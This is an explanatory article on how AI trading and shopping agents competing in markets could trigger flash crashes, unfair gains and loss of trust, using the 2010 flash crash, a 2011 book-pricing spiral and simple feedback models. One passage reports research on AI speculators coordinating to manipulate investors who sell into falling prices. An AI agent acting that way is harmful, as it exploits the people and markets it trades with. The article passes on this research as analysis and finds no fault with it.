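# Market crashes, unfair distribution and loss of trust when AI agents compete in markets

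## What are competing AI agents, and where do they already trade?

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as trades or offers, to reach a goal set by its owner. In 2026, ordinary investors began giving agents money and brokerage accounts, and card companies began letting agents pay for purchases. Each agent works for one owner, so when many owners' agents are in the same market, they compete for the same bargains and customers. This competition can harm the market even if every agent does exactly what its owner asked.

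The usual precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs took part in a plunge in American share prices that lasted minutes. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), treats the crash as a warning for an economy in which AI agents deal with one another faster than people can follow.

### Rules, tables and agents

Automated trading is much older than AI agents. Its simplest form is a fixed rule, such as selling 100 shares if the price drops 2% in an hour. A person writes the rule, and anyone who has read it knows what the program will do.

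A Q-learning program works out a rule for itself by trial and error. It keeps a table with one row for each situation it can meet and one column for each action it can take. Every cell holds a score, Q(s, a), for how well action a has paid in situation s. Suppose the program takes action a, earns a profit r and lands in a new situation s′. It then replaces the old score with

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

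Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the newest result shifts the score, and γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later profits count relative to present ones. The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available to the program in the new situation. If two sellers can each choose among ten prices, and the situation is the pair of prices they charged last time, the table has 100 rows and 1,000 cells. The program fills the cells by trying prices, more or less at random at first. It has no information about books, customers or the law beyond what is in the table.

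The agents that brokers now offer run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can serve many different agents. This is usually a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns a language model into an agent. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Software around the model converts its text into actions, such as an order to a broker, and feeds the results back to it. Chess engines and rule-based automation also have loops, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, so what is new is how general these agents are.

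An owner can instruct a language-model agent in plain English, and the agent doesn't need a long period of trial and error because its model has already learned a great deal from text. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) says that this adaptability and a grasp of language distinguish such agents from conventional algorithmic trading. They can use a headline or a company report, which a price rule cannot. But they are also less predictable. Language models sometimes fabricate answers, and a small change in the wording of an instruction can change what they do, so nobody can be certain from an agent's instructions how it will trade.

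### How an order moves a price

On most stock exchanges buyers and sellers meet in an order book, a running list of offers to buy and offers to sell, each with a quantity and a price. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at $10.00 | 100 shares at $10.02 |
| 200 shares at $9.99 | 200 shares at $10.03 |
| 300 shares at $9.95 | 300 shares at $10.07 |

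Someone who must sell 400 shares at once has to accept the best offers to buy. The first 100 shares sell for $10.00 each, the next 200 for $9.99 and the last 100 for $9.95. The seller receives $3,993, which is $7 less than 400 shares at $10.00. The best remaining offer to buy is now $9.95, and this drop of half a per cent is the order's price impact. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. If there had been offers to buy 5,000 shares at $10.00, the same sale would not have moved the price.

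Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices, here two cents a share. They lose money when they buy from someone who knows that the price is about to fall. The Information, a business news site, explained in July 2026 that trading firms therefore like the orders of small investors, which seldom signal a wider move, and pay brokers to receive them. The site added that if AI agents come to act on news faster than people do, firms could find it harder to profit from the agents' orders. A market maker who expects to lose money will offer less, or at worse prices, so liquidity depends in part on who market makers think they are trading with.

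### Why the concern is competition

In the earlier example, selling 400 shares cost the seller $7 in price impact. If a second seller then sells 200 shares before any new offers arrive, they fetch $9.95 each, or $1,990 in total, instead of the $1,999 they would have fetched before the first sale. The second seller loses $9, more than the first lost on twice as many shares, but this loss doesn't appear in the first seller's accounts. An agent whose owner judges it by its own profit has no reason to take that loss into account.

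A lower price hurts sellers and helps buyers, so most of the $9 in a single fall like this is a transfer between them rather than a loss to the market as a whole. The market as a whole loses when the fall triggers further sales, drives market makers away, or makes the price a poor guide to value.

The same structure appears outside finance. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday room on the same date for two users. Only one user can have the room, even though both assistants work correctly. How the users fare depends on how the assistants bid against each other and on the rules of the bidding.

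An owner who tests an agent alone and finds no fault still does not know what will happen when it interacts with agents that other people built. Reid and colleagues point out that no single organisation can test the whole system, because it cannot inspect the other parties' agents. The number of possible interactions also rises with the square of the number of systems, as Chiodo and Müller (2025) note in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*. Ten programs form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

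### The two booksellers of 2011

Two very simple programs can produce an absurd price. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's Berkeley laboratory went to Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a biology text then out of print. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

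Eisen watched the page for days and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its only rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to get the book from someone else, so it needed a margin over the going price.

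Suppose bordeebook charges p one day. Profnath then sets its price at 0.9983p, and bordeebook responds with 1.270589 times that, or about 1.2684p. After n rounds, bordeebook's price is 1.2684ⁿ times p. At one round a day, it rises about 27% daily and doubles roughly every three days. More generally, if one seller charges a times the other's price and the other charges b times the first's, the price after n rounds is (ab)ⁿ times its starting value. It grows exponentially if ab is above 1, falls towards zero if ab is below 1, and stays constant if ab equals 1.

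The recorded prices fit the formula closely. On the second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds of the formula give $23.7 million, which matches the actual peak on 18 April 2011. Somebody evidently noticed the next day, because profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's price followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. Under the same two rules, prices would have taken about 51 days to return to the peak if nobody had intervened again.

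Each program applied its rule without error, and neither rule could make prices spiral by itself. Against a human rival who kept the price at $40, profnath would have charged $39.93 and bordeebook $50.82. Prices spiralled because the two programs' multipliers had a product greater than 1, and each seller had chosen only one of them. Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check on its prices, and a ceiling of $500 would have stopped the spiral.

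The case is a limited guide to AI agents. Eisen mentions no sale at the inflated prices, so the episode probably did little harm. A language-model agent, unlike a fixed pricing formula, might also recognise that no textbook is worth $23 million. But share prices have no such obvious ceiling, and the behaviour of language-model agents is much harder to predict than prices set by two fixed multipliers. Once Eisen and his friends could predict a seller's price to the fifth digit, they began to think about ways to exploit it.

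### The three harms

A flash crash is a very large fall in price that happens within minutes, without news about value to explain it, and mostly reverses soon afterwards. Unfair distribution is a division of the gains that fails a stated standard of fairness, such as equal access, informed consent or reward for value provided. Loss of trust is a decline in people's confidence that they will not be cheated or exploited in a market, large enough that they stop taking part.

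Crashes, unfair distribution and loss of trust can occur separately. Prices may stay stable while the owners of the best agents take most of the gains, and people may leave a market even though it has treated them fairly.

### Deployment by late 2026

How urgent these risks are depends on how many agents trade and with how much money. The best-documented case is Robinhood, an American trading app with about 29 million customers. On 27 May 2026, the company announced that customers would soon be able to let AI agents trade shares from a separate account holding only the money they put into it, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Customers had to connect their own agent. The Information reported that by early July they had opened more than 70,000 such accounts and were mostly experimenting. Some used the agents only for research,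 and others set different agents against each other to see which did better.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had agent accounts, which is about one customer in 190. It also said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, a Fortune article (Roberts, 2026), describes these uses as transactions, but a tool use may only be a price check. The figures work out to about 200 uses per account per day, which is more plausible as a count of lookups than of trades by small investors.

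The company also announced agents inside its own app that day, for people with no technical skill. A customer names the agent, picks one of a few models (the demonstration Fortune saw offered two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) and types an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". By default the agent must ask before each trade, but the customer can switch that off. Roberts wrote that all 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood's own announcement said only that the agents were "coming soon" for eligible customers in the United States.

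The feature was in the app by Robinhood's call with investors on 27 October, though the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said it was still early. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call, reports that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts, on a platform with nearly $400 billion. Agents therefore managed roughly one dollar in 1,600, or about $1,700 per account if the number of accounts had not grown since September. Sums this small can hardly move the American stock market, though they could move the price of a thinly traded share. Tenev also said that use was accelerating. eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect agents too, according to Roberts.

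Professional firms have been slower than small investors to let AI agents trade. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech of 30 June, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. On 20 November, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that professional traders did not expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but it agrees with what Breeden found. For now, small investors have gone furthest in letting agents place orders, and their orders go to trading firms and exchanges whose own systems mostly use older kinds of automation.

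Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far used shopping agents mainly for recommendations, while humans made the payment. However, services that let agents pay already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay went live in Australia in January 2026 for holders of certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards, and Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Robinhood's announcement in May also covered purchases by agents on its credit cards.

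The sellers that Reid and colleagues consulted limited their customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, such as using a fixed handbook to answer queries, and rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. But consumers' agents had begun to use those services, sometimes without the seller knowing that the user was an agent.

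## How can strategies that are sensible one by one bring a market down together?

The two booksellers' programs drove a price up because each reacted to the other's last price. Trading agents that sell when a price falls can drive it down in much the same way, because their sales lower it further. How far it falls depends on how much selling each drop triggers, whether agents gain by selling before one another, how similar the agents are, and whether market makers keep buying.

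### A fall that causes further falls

Suppose an owner has $100, of which $60 is in shares, and never wants to have less than $80. She tells her agent to hold shares worth three times her cushion, which is the amount by which her wealth exceeds $80. The cushion is now $20, so the agent holds $60 of shares. If share prices fall 1%, her shares are worth $59.40 and her cushion shrinks to $19.40. Three times that is $58.20, so the agent sells $1.20 of shares. If prices keep falling, the agent keeps selling, and by the time her wealth is down to $80 it holds no shares. Portfolio insurance, which large investors used before the crash of October 1987, worked on the same principle.

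For one owner the rule is reasonable protection, because her sales are too small to move the price. When many owners use it, their sales lower the price, and the lower price calls for more sales. Let k be the further fall that each unit of fall causes. A shock s then leads to a second fall of ks, a third of k²s and so on, and the total is

s + ks + k²s + … = s / (1 − k)

The feedback multiplier is the total fall divided by the shock that began it, which here is 1/(1 − k). For a shock of 2%:

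| k | Successive falls | Total fall | Feedback multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% … | 4% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2%, 1.8%, 1.62%, 1.46% … | 20% | 10 |
| 1 | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% … | no limit | no limit |

When k is 1, each fall causes another just as large, and when k is above 1, each fall is larger than the last. A real price would not fall forever, because the agents would run out of shares to sell or other people would start buying, and either would lower k. Below 1, a small increase in k matters more the closer k is to 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 adds less than half a percentage point to the total fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 20% to 40%.

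*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a study of agents that manage small investors' savings, shows what determines k. Suppose agents manage 10% of a market, and half of that money follows the cushion rule above. A 1% fall in prices makes them sell 1.2% of the holdings under the rule, which is 0.06% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, this sale lowers them by 0.3%, so k is 0.3 and a 2% shock becomes a fall of about 2.9%. If agents managed a third of the market instead, k would be 1.

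The formula assumes that k is the same in every round, but it probably isn't. Price impact usually grows more slowly than order size. By a common rule of thumb, four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far. Kohli points out that k then shrinks as the selling builds up, so a cascade tends to limit itself. In his simulations, falls did not become explosive at any of the agent market shares he tested, which ranged from 1% to 15%. However, the same amount of selling moves prices further when they are already volatile, so k is highest in a turbulent market.

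The formula also leaves out buyers who know roughly what a share is worth and have money to spend. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) reports a simulation in which the price tends to return to the share's underlying value. The simulation also includes investors who had borrowed to buy shares and had to sell when their losses grew. When trouble spread from another market, these investors made no measurable difference, because they could always sell at close to full value. A direct shock to the market did start the spiral of forced sales. The result is less reassuring if informed buyers with money are absent in the minutes when a price is falling, and the simulation assumes the pull towards value instead of explaining it.

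In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette measured feedback in futures on American share indices by estimating how many further price changes each price change sets off on average. They found that this number rose between 1998 and 2010, and that growth in trading did not explain the rise. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the method, describes a rival estimate in which the number stayed very close to 1 throughout. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) explains that each chain of price changes eventually dies out if the number is below 1, but can continue indefinitely without exploding if it is exactly 1. The rival estimate would mean that nearly all price changes are reactions to earlier ones and very few to news. It would not mean that a 2% fall usually becomes a 20% one, since the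 method counts tiny movements in both directions.

Investors who reliably sell when prices fall also give others a reason to cause the initial fall deliberately. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

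### The race to sell first

An agent may join a cascade that it can foresee, and feedback doesn't explain why. Suppose two agents hold equal blocks of the same share when bad news cuts the value of each block by $2,000. If both hold, each loses that $2,000. If one sells right away and the other holds, the seller gets out before the price has fully adjusted and loses only $1,000. The other agent's loss limit then forces it to sell when few buyers are left, and it loses $8,000. If both sell right away, they compete for the same buyers and lose $5,000 each.

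| | B holds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A loses $2,000, B loses $2,000 | A loses $8,000, B loses $1,000 |
| A sells | A loses $1,000, B loses $8,000 | A loses $5,000, B loses $5,000 |

A loses less by selling whatever B does. If B holds, A loses $1,000 by selling instead of $2,000 by holding. If B sells, A loses $5,000 instead of $8,000. B is in the same position, so both sell and lose $10,000 between them, the worst total in the table and $6,000 more than if both had held. Neither agent has made a mistake, and better forecasting would not help, because an agent that correctly predicted the other's choice would still sell.

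A's advantage from selling is $1,000 if B holds but $3,000 if B sells. Economists call this strategic complementarity: one participant's move makes the same move more attractive to the rest. It is central to a 2025 model by the economists Danielsson and Uthemann, who argue that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. Kohli attributes their result to complementarity, speed and the use of common data. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, an AI system facing a shock has many possible responses, but each amounts to either running or staying, and choosing wrongly can mean bankruptcy. Because those who run do best by running early, a system that can analyse a shock in seconds has a strong incentive to act just as quickly.

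Speed can also make a market calmer. Suppose we change the table so that a lone seller loses $3,000 instead of $1,000, because a hurried sale fetches such a poor price. Each agent now does best to do whatever it expects the other to do. Two agents that quickly conclude that the shock is minor, and expect each other to conclude the same, will both hold, and the market will be calmer than if nervous people had been in charge. But a modest suspicion is enough to make both sell, because selling saves an agent $3,000 if the other sells and loses it only $1,000 if the other holds. An agent should therefore sell once it thinks the chance of the other selling is above one in four.

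This second version is structured like a bank run, in which depositors can safely leave their money in the bank unless too many others withdraw. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) gave language-model agents this choice. The bank failed 77% of the time on average, and 26% of the time once the agents could form coalitions. A real market differs from a game that agents can solve by talking to one another, because its agents belong to strangers and can't make binding promises not to sell.

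A faster crisis can also be a worse one, probably because people who might stop the fall need time to notice it, decide what the shares are worth and find the money. The table doesn't show this effect, since its losses don't depend on how fast the crisis unfolds. In *Stablecoins are run optimised instruments*, Danielsson and Macrae apply this reasoning to stablecoins, which are privately issued digital tokens meant to hold a fixed price against a currency, usually the dollar. They argue that cheap trading at all hours leads holders to leave together, which could compress a crisis into minutes or hours, and that AI will make this worse.

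The race depends on the loss limit that forces the slower agent to sell. If A's owner can wait until the price recovers, A loses only the $2,000 from the news, even when B sells. A then does better by holding than by selling alongside B, so the two no longer both sell. An owner with spare cash can do better still by buying what B sells. Waiting requires capital and an instruction that allows the agent to hold through a loss.

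### A million agents that behave like two

Buyers and sellers mostly cancel out in a large market, which helps keep it calm. If a million people decide independently whether to buy or sell, the difference between the two sides is tiny compared with the total. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers don't decide independently, and Breeden warned in her June speech that they could amplify volatility in times of stress, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

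A short calculation shows how much likeness matters. Let N agents each place an order, positive for buying and negative for selling, scaled so that it averages zero over time and has a variance of 1. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' orders, where 0 means that the orders are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the sum of all orders contains N terms of 1, one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms that average ρ, one for each ordered pair of different agents:

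Var(sum) = N + N(N − 1)ρ

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order, [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. With n independent agents the variance of the average order would be 1/n. The effective number of decision-makers is the n that makes the two equal:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For a million agents that each typically trade one share, the formula gives these results:

| Average correlation ρ | Effective number of decision-makers | Typical gap between shares bought and sold |
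|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 707,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

When N is large, the effective number is close to 1/ρ, so adding agents barely raises it. Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice by comparing two agents, reduces the effective number of decision-makers from a million to about a hundred. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) makes a similar point about large losses: when many agents share a foundation model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are.

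Competition can push agents towards the same trades. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, note that investment systems learn from the same price histories, news and company filings, often using similar models retrained at similar times. An owner who gives up the best available data or method to be different gets worse forecasts, while everyone shares the benefit of a more varied market. In their model, shared signals lose their value faster as more investors trade on them, which leads investors to spend more on AI to find new ones.

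One limitation of the formula for studying crashes is that it measures how much the agents' orders move together, but not whether they are selling the whole market or swapping one share for another. If a million agents decide that one carmaker will outperform its rival, they buy the first and sell the second, and the overall market hardly moves. Kohli encountered this limitation in a simulation of 20 large American companies' shares. He measured the agents' effect by the price falls they caused over the worst 1% of five-day periods. This measure was the same whether one model provider dominated the market or the agents were spread evenly over ten. Giving the agents' risk rules different settings, so that they didn't all sell at the same level of volatility or loss, reduced it by 52%. Spreading each trade over five days reduced it by 24%, and over ten days by 36%.

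Meng and Chen attribute the trouble to correlated predictions rather than correlated execution. They say two funds with the same forecasts crowd each other even if they place their orders by different methods. Their disagreement with Kohli, who blames automation, is partly about words. By execution, Meng and Chen mean the software that splits up and routes orders, whereas Kohli's automation includes the rules that decide when to sell. The two models also represent different markets. Meng and Chen's has only one risky asset, so agents that share a gloomy forecast can't move their money into another share. Kohli's model is therefore the better guide to a fall in the whole market, and Meng and Chen's to a crash in a single share, where Kohli also finds that shared opinions cause crowding. However, Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, and he acknowledges that data on real agents' trading at scale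 don't yet exist.

### When market makers stop buying

A rush to buy or sell does less damage if someone is willing to take the other side. Market makers normally do, but *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains why they are unreliable when prices fall. They try to keep their own holdings close to zero, and competition has narrowed the gap between their buying and selling prices almost to the break-even point. A single purchase from a better-informed seller can cost them far more than they earn from that gap.

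A market maker limits how many shares it will hold. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) derives two thresholds for a market maker whose holdings are growing. Above one, it does best to withdraw its offers to buy, and above the other, to sell immediately at whatever price buyers are offering. Which threshold it reaches first depends on whether it is more concerned about a further price fall or the cost of an immediate sale.

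In the example of the million agents, suppose that market makers can take on 10,000 shares between them. If the agents are independent, the typical gap of 1,000 shares fits easily. If their correlation is 0.5, the typical gap is 707,000 shares, and the market makers reach their limit almost at once. *Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes how market makers that have hit their risk limits then sell aggressively to reduce their holdings, while ordinary traders leave the falling market. Limits alone don't cause this, since *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (2020) proves that in its model a single market maker under normal conditions never reaches its limits and so never panics. Market makers also hold so little that their forced sales added only a negligible volume in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, which suggests that their absence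 as buyers does more harm than their sales.

Offers can also disappear before anyone's holdings are full. *Liquidity Effects of Trading Frequency* (2015) describes a rising market in which potential sellers all expect the price to go up. They raise their asking prices by much more than the expected rise, until no buyer finds it worth trading. The equivalent in a falling market would be market makers who share a pessimistic forecast and bid far below it. This would be more likely if they all used similar AI models to forecast prices.

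A loss of liquidity also raises k. The earlier example, in which k was 0.3, assumed that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%. If market makers withdraw at the start and the same sale lowers prices by 15%, k becomes 0.9. The 2% shock then leads to a fall of 20% instead of 2.9%, although the agents' rules and the amount of money they manage haven't changed. A loss of liquidity can also spread from one share to another. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) describes days on which offers to buy certain shares dwindled and then disappeared while offers to sell soared. In its explanation, this spreads because investors who can't sell one share may panic and sell others they own.

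In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether market makers withdraw by studying 148 sharp falls in 37 leading French shares in 2013, using records that identify the type of trader behind each order. These market makers had signed contracts with the exchange to keep offering to buy and sell. They bought when a single share fell, but when several shares fell together they began to sell as well, usually after banks trading on their own account had started the fall. Prices overshot by 0.78% on average in the falls that hit several shares, compared with 0.33% in the others.

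The contracts gave market makers little reason to keep trading during a fall. They had to offer to both buy and sell 95% of the time, so they could lower their offers or step away for the few minutes a fall lasted. The exchange paid market makers that belonged to investment banks about €25 per fall for supplying liquidity, but they lost an average of €2,800 each time they supported a single falling share. As Bellia and colleagues say, selling was rational for them, and it temporarily pushed prices below what the shares were worth.

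Slower traders did much of the buying when several shares fell at once. A recovery depends on these patient buyers, but in these falls the market makers' profits came mainly at their expense. Slower traders also need time to respond. They had it in 2013, when the falls that Bellia and colleagues examined typically took minutes, but a cascade among agents competing to sell first could leave them less time.

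## What part did automated trading play in past crashes?

Trading programs have made several crashes worse since the 1980s, usually in combination with a large human decision and a shortage of buyers. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September 2010. Researchers have disputed the causes ever since.

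### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash started in Chicago, in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, which is quicker than selling the shares one by one. If prices drop, the gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

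Share prices were already falling. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that investors were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming report on American jobs. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the staff report, the company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size, when its traders also considered price and time.

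High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within thousandths of a second and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs did too, buying E-minis in Chicago and selling the matching shares in New York. At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began selling what they had accumulated. By 2:42, Schapiro said, the Dow Jones index of 30 leading companies was down 3.9% for the day, and it fell another 5.5% in the next five minutes.

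With few lasting buyers left, the high-frequency traders dealt largely with one another. The staff report found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases were only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands 12 times before reaching someone who kept it. That would add 12 contracts to the volume, and because the program sold at 9% of volume, it would then sell another 1.08 contracts. The program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but much of that volume was the same contracts being resold.

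Relatively small sales began to move the price sharply. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, said that the E-mini dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second when several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. CME Group told the SEC that about 1.6 million contracts had changed hands in that hour. Sales of less than a thousandth of the hour's volume had therefore moved the index future by more than 1%. By 2:45:28, offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds.

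When trading resumed, prices steadied. The E-mini had lost 5.1% since 2:32, and it gained 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its sales could push prices down only when buyers were scarce.

Some individual shares reached their worst prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Many market makers had withdrawn their real offers and left only placeholders, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, were matched with these placeholders.

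Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price had to bear the loss.

### Were the fast traders to blame?

In a survey the following month, over 80% of American advisers to small investors blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined that explanation using records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. It classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded very often and held very little. These accounts did 34% of the trading on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

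The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Even together, they were far too small to absorb the 75,000 contracts the fund company wanted to sell.

The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price, and compared the crash with the three earlier days. High-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, while market makers tended to do the reverse. The market makers' pattern changed when prices fell, but the high-frequency traders' did not. On a calm day, the high-frequency traders' pattern only brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds, but in a one-sided fall it uses up the last good offers to buy just before slower sellers reach them. Shortly before the five-second pause, the high-frequency traders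 sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped steeply, while the market makers held on to theirs.

In a 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the final version, they draw no causal conclusion from the second-by-second pattern, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their work is also not an independent check on the staff report, which based part of its account on an early draft of the paper.

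The unchanged pattern, sometimes taken as a defence of high-frequency trading, also shows a limit of testing. A program can do more harm than usual while behaving as usual, because the market around it has changed. Someone who had tested these programs on 3 May would have seen nothing new to worry about in their behaviour on 6 May.

Heavy automated traffic doesn't produce a flash crash by itself. Aldrich and colleagues compared the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when investors were similarly nervous and the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices followed much the same path during the same hour of the afternoon, but didn't suddenly plunge.

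### Prices that came apart

The high-frequency traders took on only a small part of what the fund company and other investors were selling. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who were probably arbitraging between markets bought most of the difference. Arbitrageurs of this kind buy in one market and sell the equivalent in another, so they pass the selling on to the second market. For example, there might be offers to buy 1,000 contracts in Chicago and offers to buy shares equivalent to another 9,000 in New York. While arbitrageurs are active, someone selling 5,000 contracts in Chicago can in effect reach all 10,000 offers. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the 1,000 in Chicago, and the price there collapses even though the offers in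 New York haven't changed.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that this is what happened. Just before the crash, prices stopped matching across trading venues, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first, according to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The order of events fits their explanation, but they call the evidence only suggestive. Arbitrageurs may have stopped trading between venues because prices were already moving too wildly to trust, in which case the gaps between venues were a result of the turmoil rather than its cause.

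Late data could have had the same effect. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 began to arrive late about when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't tell which prices were current, and returned once the labels made this clear. If so, the five-second pause explains less of the recovery. But the rush of trading may equally have caused the delay, and Aldrich and colleagues left the question open.

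### The trader in London

In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis on his own in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders, usually at least three price steps above the best offer. When the market price changed, it moved all of them within about half a second, so hardly anyone could accept them. This could work because many trading programs compare the number of sell orders with the number of buy orders and treat an excess of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016).

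On the day of the crash, Sarao's program ran for more than four hours. Its orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book, according to CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. In the settlement he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders and agreed to pay about $38.6 million. He also pleaded guilty to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his help in identifying other market cheats.

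His admissions are good evidence that he spoofed, but they only weakly support the claim that he caused the crash. He made them in a settlement that also barred him from disputing them in public, and they were never tested at trial. Figures in the court order suggest that his program had a small effect. The E-mini fell by an average of more than one price step (about 0.025%) while the program was active, compared with about 200 steps in the crash.

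Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's orders caused the crash, using every order in the book at one-millisecond intervals. Large imbalances far from the current price, the kind Sarao created, had almost no relationship with later prices. They conclude that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data fit a large sale carried out clumsily in an unsettled market. They can't rule out that some programs tracked those distant orders and withdrew because of them, since only the trading firms know what their programs were designed to monitor.

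The fund company's sale is therefore the best-supported trigger. Fast trading and broken links between venues help explain why the sale had such a large effect, and these explanations are compatible. CME Group, whose exchange was at the centre of events, maintained that its markets had worked properly. Its safeguard did work, but almost no buyers were left for its most heavily traded contract.

### Common rules, similar holdings and forced sales

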